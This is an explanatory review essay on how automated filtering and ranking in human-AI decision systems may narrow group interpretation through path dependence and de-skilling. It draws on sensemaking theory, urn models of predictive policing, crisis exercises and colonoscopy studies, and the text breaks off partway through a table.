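# Path dependence and de-skilling in human-AI decision systems: how automation can narrow the way groups interpret events

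## What does it mean for people and an automated system to interpret events together?

Hospitals, police forces, banks and emergency services receive more messages, readings and records than their staff can go through. Many therefore use software to filter the material, then rank and summarise what remains, and people act on the result. A human-AI decision system consists of the people and the one or more automated systems that jointly determine the decision. Researchers in organisation studies, ethics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether these systems change how a group understands events over the years, and in particular whether the group comes to see fewer possibilities.

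### A night in a control room

Suppose a storm hits a city overnight, and by three in the morning the six officers in the emergency control room have 4,000 messages: calls, sensor alarms, photographs and notes from patrols. A system groups the messages by likely cause, scores each for urgency, and shows the officers the top forty with a one-paragraph summary. Most early messages come from houses along the river, so the summary is headed "river flood", and the officers send their crews to the embankment. The crews send back photographs of the embankment, which match the heading, score highly and fill the top of the next list. Meanwhile, thirty people on a hill two kilometres away have reported water in their cellars. A water main has burst there and is washing out the ground under a road. Their messages are unlike those near the top of the list and rank around 600th.

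Everyone's decisions were reasonable for a river flood. The problem arose earlier, in deciding what was happening that night, which the ranking influenced as much as the officers did. Without the system, though, the evidence would not have had a full and fair reading either. Six officers might have got through 300 messages in order of arrival, and most of those would also have come from the river.

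Suppose one officer drove in over the hill and saw water running down the road. If she disregards this because the summary points to the river, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence, including one's own observation. A colleague who pieced raw messages together for ten years but has read summaries for the last five may no longer be able to piece them together himself. This loss of a skill through lack of practice is called de-skilling. A recruit who joined after the system arrived may never have learned the skill at all, which is called never-skilling.

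An officer may accept a wrong summary because of automation bias, because he has lost the skill of interpreting messages himself, or because he never learned it. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to switch the system off and hand out the raw messages. An officer with only automation bias will do well again because he still has the skill, while a de-skilled officer will fall short of his own earlier record. A recruit who trained with the system has no earlier record, so the researcher has to compare him with people who trained without it.

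### Sensemaking and optimisation

Organisation researchers use the term sensemaking for the social process by which people work out what an ambiguous situation means while acting in it. The theory comes largely from Karl Weick of the University of Michigan, whose *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020) describes it as a cycle. People begin in flux, the unsorted stream of experience. They form a hunch, put it into words that others can share, and act on those words. Their action changes the situation, so they face a new flux that is partly of their own making, and their account has to be good enough for that too. In the control room, the hunch concerned the river, the heading put it into words, sending out the crews was the action, and the screen full of embankment photographs was the new flux.

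Groups must simplify when they interpret events, because a group that waited for certainty would never act. But acting on a simplified account can destroy the evidence that would have corrected it. Weick takes an example from Dominic Wilkinson's 2009 work on intensive care. Doctors predict that an extremely premature infant, born at 22 or 23 weeks, will very probably die, and because of this they may withdraw life support. The infant then dies as predicted, and often nobody can know how likely survival would have been with full treatment.

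People can hold on to a mistaken interpretation of events without any automated system being involved. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) reanalysed a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed 13 men in August 1949. A crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed expecting a "10:00 fire", one they could surround and isolate by ten the next morning. Spotters on the aircraft had made the same estimate. The fire they found on the ground didn't match it, and the men grew uneasy. But the foreman and a ranger were eating supper and one of the crew was taking photographs, so the men concluded that the fire couldn't be that serious, despite the evidence of their senses. Then it crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead of them. The foreman turned the crew round, told them to drop their tools, lit a second fire in the grass and ordered them to lie down where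 it had burned. The order made no sense to them, and they ran for the ridge. The foreman survived in the ashes, and only two of the men who ran lived.

The case is limited as evidence. Weick worked from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean began gathering documents only in 1976. His two living witnesses remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what came after, so any account of what the dead men thought is a reconstruction. Weick also blames a collapse of roles within the crew, so we cannot isolate the effect of the mistaken estimate. Still, the case gives a plausible picture of trained people explaining away what they saw to keep their first interpretation, which observers with a different view of the fire had shared. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) argues that continual action short-circuited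 sensemaking in a fire that killed 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. On Weick's account, acting produces new evidence, but it may also use up the time needed to think about that evidence.

Optimisation, by contrast, can begin only once there is a list of possible actions, a list of possible states of the world with a probability p(s) for each state s, and a function U(a, s) that gives the value of action a when the state is s. The optimiser then selects the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum over all states of p(s) × U(a, s). If "burst water main" is missing from the list of states, the optimiser cannot take that possibility into account when deciding whether to send a crew up the hill. People arrive at the lists through sensemaking. They also arrive at the values this way, since a group may learn only halfway through a crisis what it most wants to protect.

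The difference affects how one explains a disaster. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose study Weick discusses, asked how the pilots came to understand the situation as they did, because he had come to think that asking why they decided to fire was the wrong place to start.

Building on Weick, Tina Comes (2026) describes the extreme opposite of his cycle in *Sensemaking AI*. In this "optimisation cascade", one or more systems collect data, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out, and data analysis replaces interpretation. Comes's illustration is useful but slightly overstates the contrast. A statistical system also revises, updating its probabilities as data arrive, and may well do so faster than a tired officer. A language model can propose a cause that nobody had listed. For some control-room jobs,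 such as routing ambulances round closed roads, the objective is clear enough that optimisation is the right tool.

Most real systems fall somewhere between a neutral display and a full cascade. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) offers a way to place them, drawing on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors follow long discussions. Before a person reads anything, a system can extract items, prioritise them, connect them and present the result. The more it reshapes the raw material according to what counts as important, the more "interpretive work" it does. A lightly condensed transcript involves little of this work, while a selective summary involves a good deal. As the system does more, readers have less to do and must rely more on its selection. Cho and colleagues warn that minority opinions may be lost in the process, making agreement look firmer than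 it is. They are proposing a model and have not tested this risk.

The timing of an AI system's insights may matter as well as their quantity. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry about insights that arrive while a group's understanding is still vague. Their example is a crime inquiry in which software links clues across gaps in the evidence and presents the result in an assertive tone. They draw on earlier research on human collaboration, in which early insights could draw collaborators to one aspect before anyone had checked it. They suspect that the same happens with AI, but say this is a question for research. They also infer from other people's experiments that people tend to avoid algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences. If so, a crisis team might be less exposed to this risk than someone planning a holiday.

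### Interpretive flexibility

Comes fears the loss of interpretive flexibility, a group's capacity to hold more than one interpretation and to change its interpretation when evidence changes. Comes treats this as one capacity, but it is useful to split it into variety and revisability. Neither Comes nor Weick makes this working distinction. Variety is the number of distinct interpretations present in a group. Revisability is how readily a group gives up an interpretation when evidence goes against it.

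A group can have variety without revisability, and vice versa. In one control room, two officers might attribute a flood to the river, two to blocked drains and two to a failed pumping station, with each pair finding a reason to dismiss every new report. This group has high variety but almost no revisability. In another, all six officers might attribute the flood to the river, then drop the idea as soon as they see at four o'clock that the river gauge has been falling for an hour. They revise easily but have only one interpretation among them, so they may still be slow to find the actual cause, a burst main, which nobody had considered.

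The crew at Mann Gulch seems to have kept one shared interpretation of events for most of the afternoon, then formed several in the last minutes. The foreman understood the second fire as a refuge, while others thought he had gone mad. By then the men were spread out in smoke and deafening noise, and no one could persuade anyone else.

Weick prefers the word "equivocal" to "uncertain" because it implies several meanings at once, which is close to variety. He also recommends that people believe and doubt their past experience at the same time, which is close to revisability. He finds this habit in a safety protocol for wildland firefighters, which calls for lookouts, communication, at least two escape routes, and safety zones. The crew uses lookouts and communication to act on what it believes about the fire, and has escape routes and safety zones in case that belief is wrong. A crew that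 follows the protocol can commit fully to one interpretation and still abandon it.

Variety and revisability require different evidence. An experiment that counts how many different ideas people produce with and without a system measures variety, and researchers call a fall in that count homogenisation. It cannot show whether people would change their minds. An experiment that gives people a wrong recommendation and checks whether they override it comes closer to measuring revisability, but it provides little information about how many interpretations they were considering. A group needs to settle on an interpretation in order to act, so a drop in variety over time may be a sign of good work. It becomes a concern when it persists after the evidence no longer supports the interpretation the group chose.

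Sociologists of technology use almost the same phrase for something else. Pinch and Bijker's 1984 article, *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, describes the "interpretative flexibility" of scientific facts and technical artefacts, such as the bicycle, and the "closure mechanism" that ends it. The article is about what a finding or a machine means to different social groups before one meaning prevails, whereas in the control room the flood is what is open to interpretation.

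### Comes's argument and the review behind it

Comes's paper combines several older worries about automation. Comes argues that when a system filters and orders information, it shapes a group's first impression. First impressions can become ingrained and steer later ones, which makes the process path-dependent, meaning that early steps make similar later steps more likely. People who rely on the system may also lose the habit of critical thinking. If they hand it hard moral choices as well, they risk moral de-skilling, an idea Comes takes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, in which people lose the ability to notice, weigh and act on moral considerations because they no longer practice it. People also form a sense of who they are partly through what they do and how others respond, a process called identity construction that Weick counts as part of sensemaking. A system that changes the work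 may therefore change the worker's idea of the role. Together, these effects would leave a group less able to reinterpret a situation just when it needs to.

The paper also reviews research on human-centred AI, a field that aims to design systems around human values and control. Comes searched the Scopus database in February 2025, found 419 articles after removing duplicates, and kept 101 after screening. In 66 of the 101, one system supports one person. Only 22 deal with systems that interact with several people: 13 on human-AI teams and nine on a single system that serves many users. One-person set-ups account for 18 of 29 experiments, but also for eight of 11 qualitative studies and 18 of 28 perspective papers, whose writers were free to consider any arrangement, so laboratory convenience alone does not explain the imbalance. Explainability appears as a design principle in 45 papers, and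 no paper combines agency, control and autonomy.

Comes, working alone, coded every paper in the review, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. Some counts are also inconsistent, with the number of papers on autonomous systems given as ten in one place and 13 in another. Neither problem is likely to overturn a ratio of 66 to 22. The search terms matter more. Comes looked for papers that describe themselves as human-centred AI, a label that decades of work on pilots, clinicians and plant operators never used. The gap is therefore in research that calls itself human-centred AI, and most of the evidence on skill and reliance has to come from other work.

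More importantly, a count of what researchers study can't show what automation does to groups. In places, Comes writes as though the narrowing were established, stating for instance that automation narrows how problems are framed. But when proposing future research, Comes treats the same claims as open questions, asking how automation affects identity and moral skill over time and how optimisation affects interpretive flexibility. Comes calls for long-running studies and for experiments that measure these things before and after a group starts using a system, and suggests some designs that might preserve flexibility. The paper therefore offers a hypothesis and a research agenda, but no findings on whether groups' interpretations actually narrow.

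### The causal chain

Laid out as a sequence, the hypothesis has five links. Each could fail while the others hold.

1. Filtered information: the group sees mainly what the system selects. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters less if officers routinely open messages far down the list.
2. Less practice: officers interpret raw material less often, and the skill fades or never forms. This link fails if long-term users do as well without the system as comparable people who never had it.
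3. Changed roles: officers come to regard themselves as checkers of a summary, and feel that working out the cause is no longer their job. Against this would count officers who still treat a doubtful summary as theirs to investigate.
4. Fewer interpretations: variety falls. Groups with the system would have to produce fewer distinct readings of the same events than groups without it.
5. Harder revision: the group gives up a failing interpretation later than it otherwise would, or never. The end state is lock-in, where leaving the path has become very costly or unlikely.

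The order is uncertain. Showing the same forty messages on all six screens could reduce the variety of interpretations on the first night, long before anyone lost a skill or thought differently about the job. In that case, showing the officers different lists might help a lot, while better training would do little. Whether the system reduces or increases variety also depends on how it ranks messages. If its designers had reserved five of the forty places for the messages that fitted the heading worst, reports about the cellars on the hill might have been on screen by half past three.

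## When does an early interpretation decide later ones?

In the control room, the crews went to the embankment because of the heading "river flood", and their photographs kept that heading at the top of the list. Comes expects effects like this to last far longer than one night. Quick fixes that people decide on with an AI system also change infrastructure, working relationships and expectations, and these limit what the group can choose later. Comes calls this path dependence, a term from economics, where it means more than "history matters".

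Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, trace path dependence to two economists. In 1985 Paul David asked why typists still used the QWERTY keyboard after more than a hundred years, although more efficient layouts existed. He answered that a few early events had given QWERTY a lead, and that each new user then gained by choosing what others already used. In 1989 Brian Arthur built the first formal theory of such processes. They are driven by increasing returns, which means that each time someone adopts an option, it becomes more attractive to the next person. At the start, several results are possible, and nobody can predict which one the course of events will produce. By the end, people can no longer switch, even if something better is available.

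A process is path-dependent only if it reinforces itself in this way. If any influence of the past were enough, almost everything people do would count as path-dependent.

### An urn with two interpretations

The standard model is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3, and after another red it is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 if each ball were returned without adding another.

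After those three draws, 80% of the balls are red. If the same three reds had come up when the urn already held fifty balls of each colour, the share of red would have risen from 50% to only 51.5%. Early draws count for more because the urn holds fewer balls to outweigh them. If you keep drawing, the share of red eventually settles down, but at the start every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After three reds in the first three draws, the chance of a long-run red majority is already 15/16.

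A red ball now stands for a piece of evidence that the river has flooded, and a black ball for evidence of a burst main. Whenever a crew is free, the officers send it to check one of the two explanations, each with a probability equal to its share of the evidence so far. There is water in both places, so the crew always finds evidence for the explanation it was sent to check. A dozen control rooms could start with the same two messages, face the same flooding and finish the night with very different ideas of what had happened.

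At an 80% share, one crew in five still goes up the hill, so the process has not locked in. Suppose instead that the officers always follow whichever interpretation is ahead. If the first ball is red, red leads by two to one, so they choose red again, and the first draw decides every later choice. A screen that shows only the top forty of 4,000 messages is closer to this rule than to the original urn.

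The urn model assumes reinforcement, which a researcher would have to prove in a real case. Sydow and colleagues point out that in Arthur's version, the designer builds it in from the start. In a control room, a crew might radio back that the embankment is dry, and that report would add no red ball to the urn.

### How organisations get onto a path

Sydow and colleagues adapted path dependence theory to organisations and divided the process into three phases. In the preformation phase, people have a wide choice, although existing routines and culture already favour some options. The formation phase begins when one of their choices happens to set off a self-reinforcing process, which progressively narrows their options. In the lock-in phase, a single pattern dominates and even newcomers have to adopt it. Because organisations are less rigid than keyboard layouts, Sydow and colleagues describe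 their lock-in as a corridor within which people can still vary the pattern a little.

They name four mechanisms that can drive the formation phase. Suppose an emergency service has classed most of its floods as river floods for several winters:

- Coordination: officers hand over to the next shift faster when everyone uses the same category.
- Complementarity: the pumps, the rosters and the report forms all suit river floods, and each makes the others more useful.
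- Learning: crews get quicker at embankment work, so any other response looks slow by comparison. (A loop between skill and reliance on a system could work in a similar way.)
- Adaptive expectations: an officer picks the category because she expects her colleagues to pick it and doesn't want to be the odd one out.

These mechanisms explain why people repeat an action. For an interpretation to become fixed, the results of the action also have to keep confirming it. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, suggest that this can happen when outcomes begin only to confirm the belief people acted on. They discuss Yahoo!, whose managers were convinced that they should never enter a joint venture that limited the firm's ability to evolve. If things went well, the rule would seem right. If things went badly, the managers could conclude that something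 had limited the firm's ability to evolve, and the rule would still seem right.

The 2009 article gives an older example from the management writer Douglas McGregor. Managers who believe their staff dislike work impose tight controls. The staff become passive in response, and the managers take this as proof. The managers' belief creates its own evidence, whereas at Yahoo! people would only fit whatever evidence came to the belief they already held. An interpretation could plausibly become fixed in either way, but Sydow and colleagues leave open when this happens and call for simulations and experiments to study it.

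### Path dependence or a shared default?

A system can narrow what people think without any path dependence. Suppose a hundred control rooms buy the same software, which its developers trained mostly on river floods. When a case is unclear, the software suggests "river flood" in every room, whatever messages come in first. The rooms share a bias, but if the developers change the default, the suggestions change the next morning.

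With path dependence, the hundred rooms would start alike and then diverge. Some would settle on the river and others on the drains or the water main, depending on which messages happened to arrive early. Interpretations would become less varied within each room but might stay varied across the country. So when users of one system converge, a shared default is the more likely cause. The two problems also need different remedies, because correcting the default would do little for a room that had already settled on its own interpretation. Nor would it help much to protect the first hour of discussion if the default returned every hour.

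Three tests help to tell the cases apart.

1. Does early history matter? Give similar groups the same evidence in different orders. If they reach the same conclusion regardless of the order, their interpretation doesn't depend on the path.
2. Does the effect outlast its cause? Take away whatever gave the interpretation its lead, for instance by switching off the system or withdrawing a false early report. If the group then changes its mind, the cause was working directly and history had little to do with it.
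3. Is reversal costly? Compare what it would take to change now with what it would have taken at the start. A group that can drop its interpretation with a word is not in lock-in, however long it has held it.

Lock-in requires a group to pass all three tests. Officers who favoured whatever they heard first, then corrected themselves after twenty minutes, would pass only the first test and show an ordinary order effect.

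Answering yes to all three questions would still not identify the mechanism. Sydow and colleagues ask researchers who claim path dependence to show a rigid pattern and then reconstruct the self-reinforcing feedback behind it. Groups may also stick to a failing course because they want to justify themselves or fear losing face, which organisation researchers call escalating commitment. Sydow and colleagues distinguish this from path dependence because such a course goes badly from the beginning, while a path starts with a period of success.

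### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software that uses past crime records to predict where patrols are needed. Officers record the crimes they find there, and these records go into the next prediction. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this loop as an urn, with red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide which area to visit, and if she finds a crime there, she adds a ball of that colour. Ensign and colleagues generously assumed that she finds crime at its true rate.

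When the two areas have the same crime rate, the model is a slow Pólya urn, because not every visit adds a ball. The starting balls and chance determine the long-run share of patrols. The police could end up sending 80% of their patrols to one of two identical areas, and their records would seem to justify the split.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if neighborhood A has a crime rate of 10% and neighborhood B a rate of 11%, the officer will eventually go only to B. A fair division would send B about 52% of the patrols, so the feedback does a great deal of harm. But this is not path dependence in the strict sense, because the officer ends up going only to B whatever happened early on.

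However, the proof concerns the very long run. For a rough estimate of how long that is, suppose that by luck the quieter area A has taken an early lead of 70 balls to 30. Each B ball attracts new balls only 1.1 times as fast as each A ball, so while the B balls multiply by k, the A balls multiply by about k^(10/11). Ignoring further chance variation, B catches up when k is about 11,000, by which time the urn holds about 670,000 balls. At one visit a day, this takes more than 17,000 years. On any timescale that matters to a police force, the early lead would determine the outcome. The answer to the first test can therefore depend on the period considered.

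Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, taken from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who had earlier simulated PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police used. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and their daily incident rates, based on estimates of drug use, were 3.69 and 2.82. Assigning patrols in proportion to these rates would send 56.7% of officers to the busier district. In 1,000-day simulations that also let old records fade, the urn moved towards sending all officers there.

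Crimes that residents report make a large difference, because these reports arrive regardless of where the patrols are. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the urn settles at one particular share, and the starting balls no longer affect it in the long run. Ensign and colleagues stress that this share is still wrong, but most of the error is gone. With the Oakland rates, their formula, which leaves out the fading of old records, gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. Calls from the hill give the control room the same protection, since people with water in their cellars will ring whether or not a crew is nearby. A ranking that puts their calls around 600th removes most of that protection.

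As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that police discard crimes found by patrols in proportion to the share of patrols sent to each area. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B. The chance that a record from A enters the data is then 0.9 × A's crime rate × 0.1, and for B it is 0.1 × B's crime rate × 0.9. The patrol shares cancel out, so the two chances differ only if the crime rates do. The police can apply this filter to the data without changing the prediction software. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the predictions varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they fluctuated around that ratio but were still very noisy.

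These results come from simulations, which assume that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction may fail where people in one area report less. The principle still applies in the control room, where officers should give less weight to evidence they have only because they went looking for it. If nine crews in ten went to the river, having nine photographs of the embankment for every one of the hill doesn't show which place is worse off. Somebody still has to visit the hill now and then, because reweighting can't replace missing photographs.

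### The crisis exercises

An urn model can't show whether trained people would notice that their evidence was lopsided and do something about it. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, including Comes, tested this with crisis professionals in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (2022). In January 2020 they brought 24 people to The Hague: 11 experienced analysts, 10 experienced decision-makers and three students, included because real crisis teams often have to take in newcomers. The participants formed three groups of seven to nine, each responsible for one fictional country in an epidemic modelled on the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016. They had to decide which districts should get treatment centres.

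In each country, one district had far more infections than the rest, but the researchers had altered the data so that each analyst's file held only one month of that district's cases. In the country whose figures they report, the monthly counts were 5, 20, 125 and 160, for a total of 310, the highest in the country. An analyst who had only the first month would have ranked the district last. The groups could find the total only by merging their files. Only one person in each group had the number of hospital beds per facility, and the others had an empty column.

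The analysts worked for two and a half hours. All three groups discovered that their infection files differed, and one of them found out early and warned the others. None of the groups corrected the figures. Someone would suggest merging the files, but the group would drop the idea. One member would then upload an incomplete file to a shared folder, and everyone would use that file. As the deadline approached, the groups started making maps and tables. No group noticed the gap in the bed data.

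The decision-makers then joined for an hour. They asked good questions, such as why some areas on the map were empty and whether the data were trustworthy, and the analysts admitted that they had been working from different files. The discussion then moved on to where the centres should go. One decision-maker said, "Indecision kills." All three groups allocated their centres using the faulty numbers.

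In the last stage, participants saw one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets and chose the ones they wanted. Five supported their group's choice of priority district and five went against it. On average, participants asked for 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), but the analysis included only 17 people. Paulus and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for one's existing view, reinforced the earlier error in a "vicious cycle".

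The exercises are good evidence that experienced people can recognise a flaw in their data and still act on the data an hour later, but they are weaker evidence of path dependence. Paulus and colleagues describe no comparison group with complete files, so we can't tell how differently the participants would have decided, or whether they would have favoured supporting evidence just as much after a sound decision. All three groups received the same kind of distortion and failed in the same way, as we would expect from a shared bias. The cause also remained throughout, since nobody merged the files. The participants felt that they had no time to do so, but this falls well short of lock-in because merging a few spreadsheets takes little work.

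The last stage is also limited because it recorded which datasets participants wanted to read but never gave them the datasets. It therefore didn't test whether they would change their minds. Someone who asks mostly for supporting evidence may still move a treatment centre when contrary evidence turns up. Participants did ask for nearly two opposing datasets each, which suggests that they were still open to contrary evidence.

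The groups also did all this without AI. They had spreadsheets and a shared folder, and the folder was enough to show everybody the same partial account. A system that merged the files automatically would have found the worst district in seconds, but one that summarised only the shared folder would have repeated the groups' mistake.

Expertise partly protects people against early impressions. *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision making* (2022) reports experiments in which 21 crisis experts were the least biased group but were still significantly affected by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one encounters. Anchoring could explain why people initially favor an interpretation, but something more would be needed to sustain that preference for years.

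### Is harmful lock-in rare?

In 1995 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in that can be remedied is rare. A related argument from standard economics, which Sydow and colleagues summarise, offers a reason to think so. Money already spent should not affect the next decision, and if a better project exists, investors will pay to switch because they stand to gain. When an organisation stays with an inferior method for years, the switch may cost more than it is worth. For example, an emergency service makes no mistake by keeping a crude flood category if retraining everybody would cost more than the occasional error.

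Sydow and colleagues dismiss Liebowitz and Margolis's work as an "economistic attempt" to make path dependence negligible, but the two positions are closer than that tone suggests. Sydow and colleagues also call lock-in rare, and they complain that critics wrongly assume they expect it in every routine.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about timing. A path may serve an organisation well for years and become harmful only when conditions change. Polaroid and Kodak had excellent skills in film photography but did not master the move to digital. Anyone looking for harm in the good years would have found none. Sydow and colleagues therefore include potential inefficiency in their definition. This makes the claim hard to refute, since nearly any settled routine could turn out badly one day. They concede that when the harm is still in the future, a researcher can offer only good reasoning,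 not proof.

A better reply is that nobody might notice the mistake. The economic argument works only if somebody can see the better option and profit by moving to it. The political scientist Paul Pierson, whom Sydow and colleagues discuss, argued that such correction is weaker in political institutions than in markets, because their goals are complex and the link between their actions and the results is uncertain. The control room likewise has no rival that would make money by finding the burst main. Sending one crew up the hill would cost very little, but only someone who already suspected the error would have a reason to do it. Wrong interpretations may thus persist even when they are easy to reverse, and "lock-in" would be the wrong word for them.

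Reversal can also become difficult, though. Blagoev and Schreyögg studied an organisation where extremely long working hours had become the norm. Its recruitment, project pricing and meeting schedules had adapted to those hours, so changing one meant changing the rest. An interpretation could become entrenched in the same way once budgets, equipment and training depend on it.

In a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau, managers' formal authority held self-reinforcing processes back at first, but its influence faded and the organisation still ended in lock-in. Obschonka, in a dissertation at the Freie Universität Berlin, found that a simulated organisation could leave its path only after a shock from outside, and that differences among its members then made leaving easier. Variety would therefore make an interpretation easier to revise. For example, two officers who have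 privately suspected the water main all night could make good use of the news that the river is falling. But the simulated members follow rules chosen by the modellers, and we can't infer from either simulation how often real organisations get stuck.

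## Do people lose skill when a system does the work for them?

Learning that the river is falling helps officers only if they can still find another explanation in the raw messages. Researchers have tested whether people lose such skills or never acquire them, using clinical studies and online experiments, but mostly with people who look for polyps, write code or add fractions.

### Why unused skills might fade

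The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 article "Ironies of automation". Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than routine work because something unusual has happened, yet the operator now gets less practice than before. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on what they learned by running it by hand, but Bainbridge's argument implies that they will lose skill without practice (de-skilling) and that their successors will never develop it (never-skilling).

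Reading good answers may be a poor substitute for practice. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished product preserves little of that work. For example, an officer who reads the heading "burst main" doesn't see the three explanations that somebody would have tried and rejected before reaching it. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how much practice people need or how fast they lose a skill without it.

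### What a convincing test needs

Researchers can test people's own skill only by taking the system away. They also need a comparison group that worked without the system over the same period, because people get better or worse for many other reasons. And they have to wait long enough for a skill to fade, which may take years in experts.

Studies that lack one of these elements are hard to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper on how to study the problem, discusses students who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in six months, during which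 daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Each round had 21 to 36 participants and no comparison group, and participants could consult ChatGPT on the test problems. The survey therefore describes a change in habits but can't show what happened to skill.

Field studies usually last long enough for skill loss to appear but lack a comparison group, while most experiments have one but end within an hour or so.

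### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so clinics track the rate closely.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the system was introduced, to give the doctors time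 to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the system arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex changed the result little, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

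The study is observational. The centres belonged to a trial that randomly assigned days with and without AI, but the fall in detection comes from comparing one period with an earlier one, and other things changed between the two. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. If doctors at the busier clinics hurried, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

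In examinations with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without AI in the same months but less than they had found before they had the system. This could mean that the doctors' own skill had declined and the system made up for part of the loss, or that the winter patients had fewer adenomas to find and the system gave its usual small boost. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that if they are right, earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because doctors in the comparison arm had already got worse at working without it.

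Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the published criticisms. Critics point to the different patient groups, the missing inspection times, the small number of doctors and the secondary outcomes. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the fall in adenomas per examination is about 20%, in line with the 21% relative fall in the detection rate. Doctors also found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to show a moderate decline reliably.

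A better reason for doubt is that the fall was uneven. The rate dropped by 12 percentage points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, but by much less at the two centres that started at around 22%. Better doctors may have had more to lose. But an unusually good three months also tends to be followed by a more ordinary period, with or without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

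Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without the system. That would be a lapse in effort or attention, which can happen much faster than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, perhaps because they were waiting for the marks. The patient is no better off either way, but a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining.

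Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in a letter to the journal, published under the same title as the study. They suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors may practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find. Whether this happened is unknown, because the study didn't measure those other tasks. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems about right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of de-skilling among clinicians.

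### Norway and Japan

If the Polish doctors had permanently lost a skill, doctors in the same position should still do worse after they stop using the system altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often the doctors found a polyp that they estimated by eye to be at least 5 millimetres.

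| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

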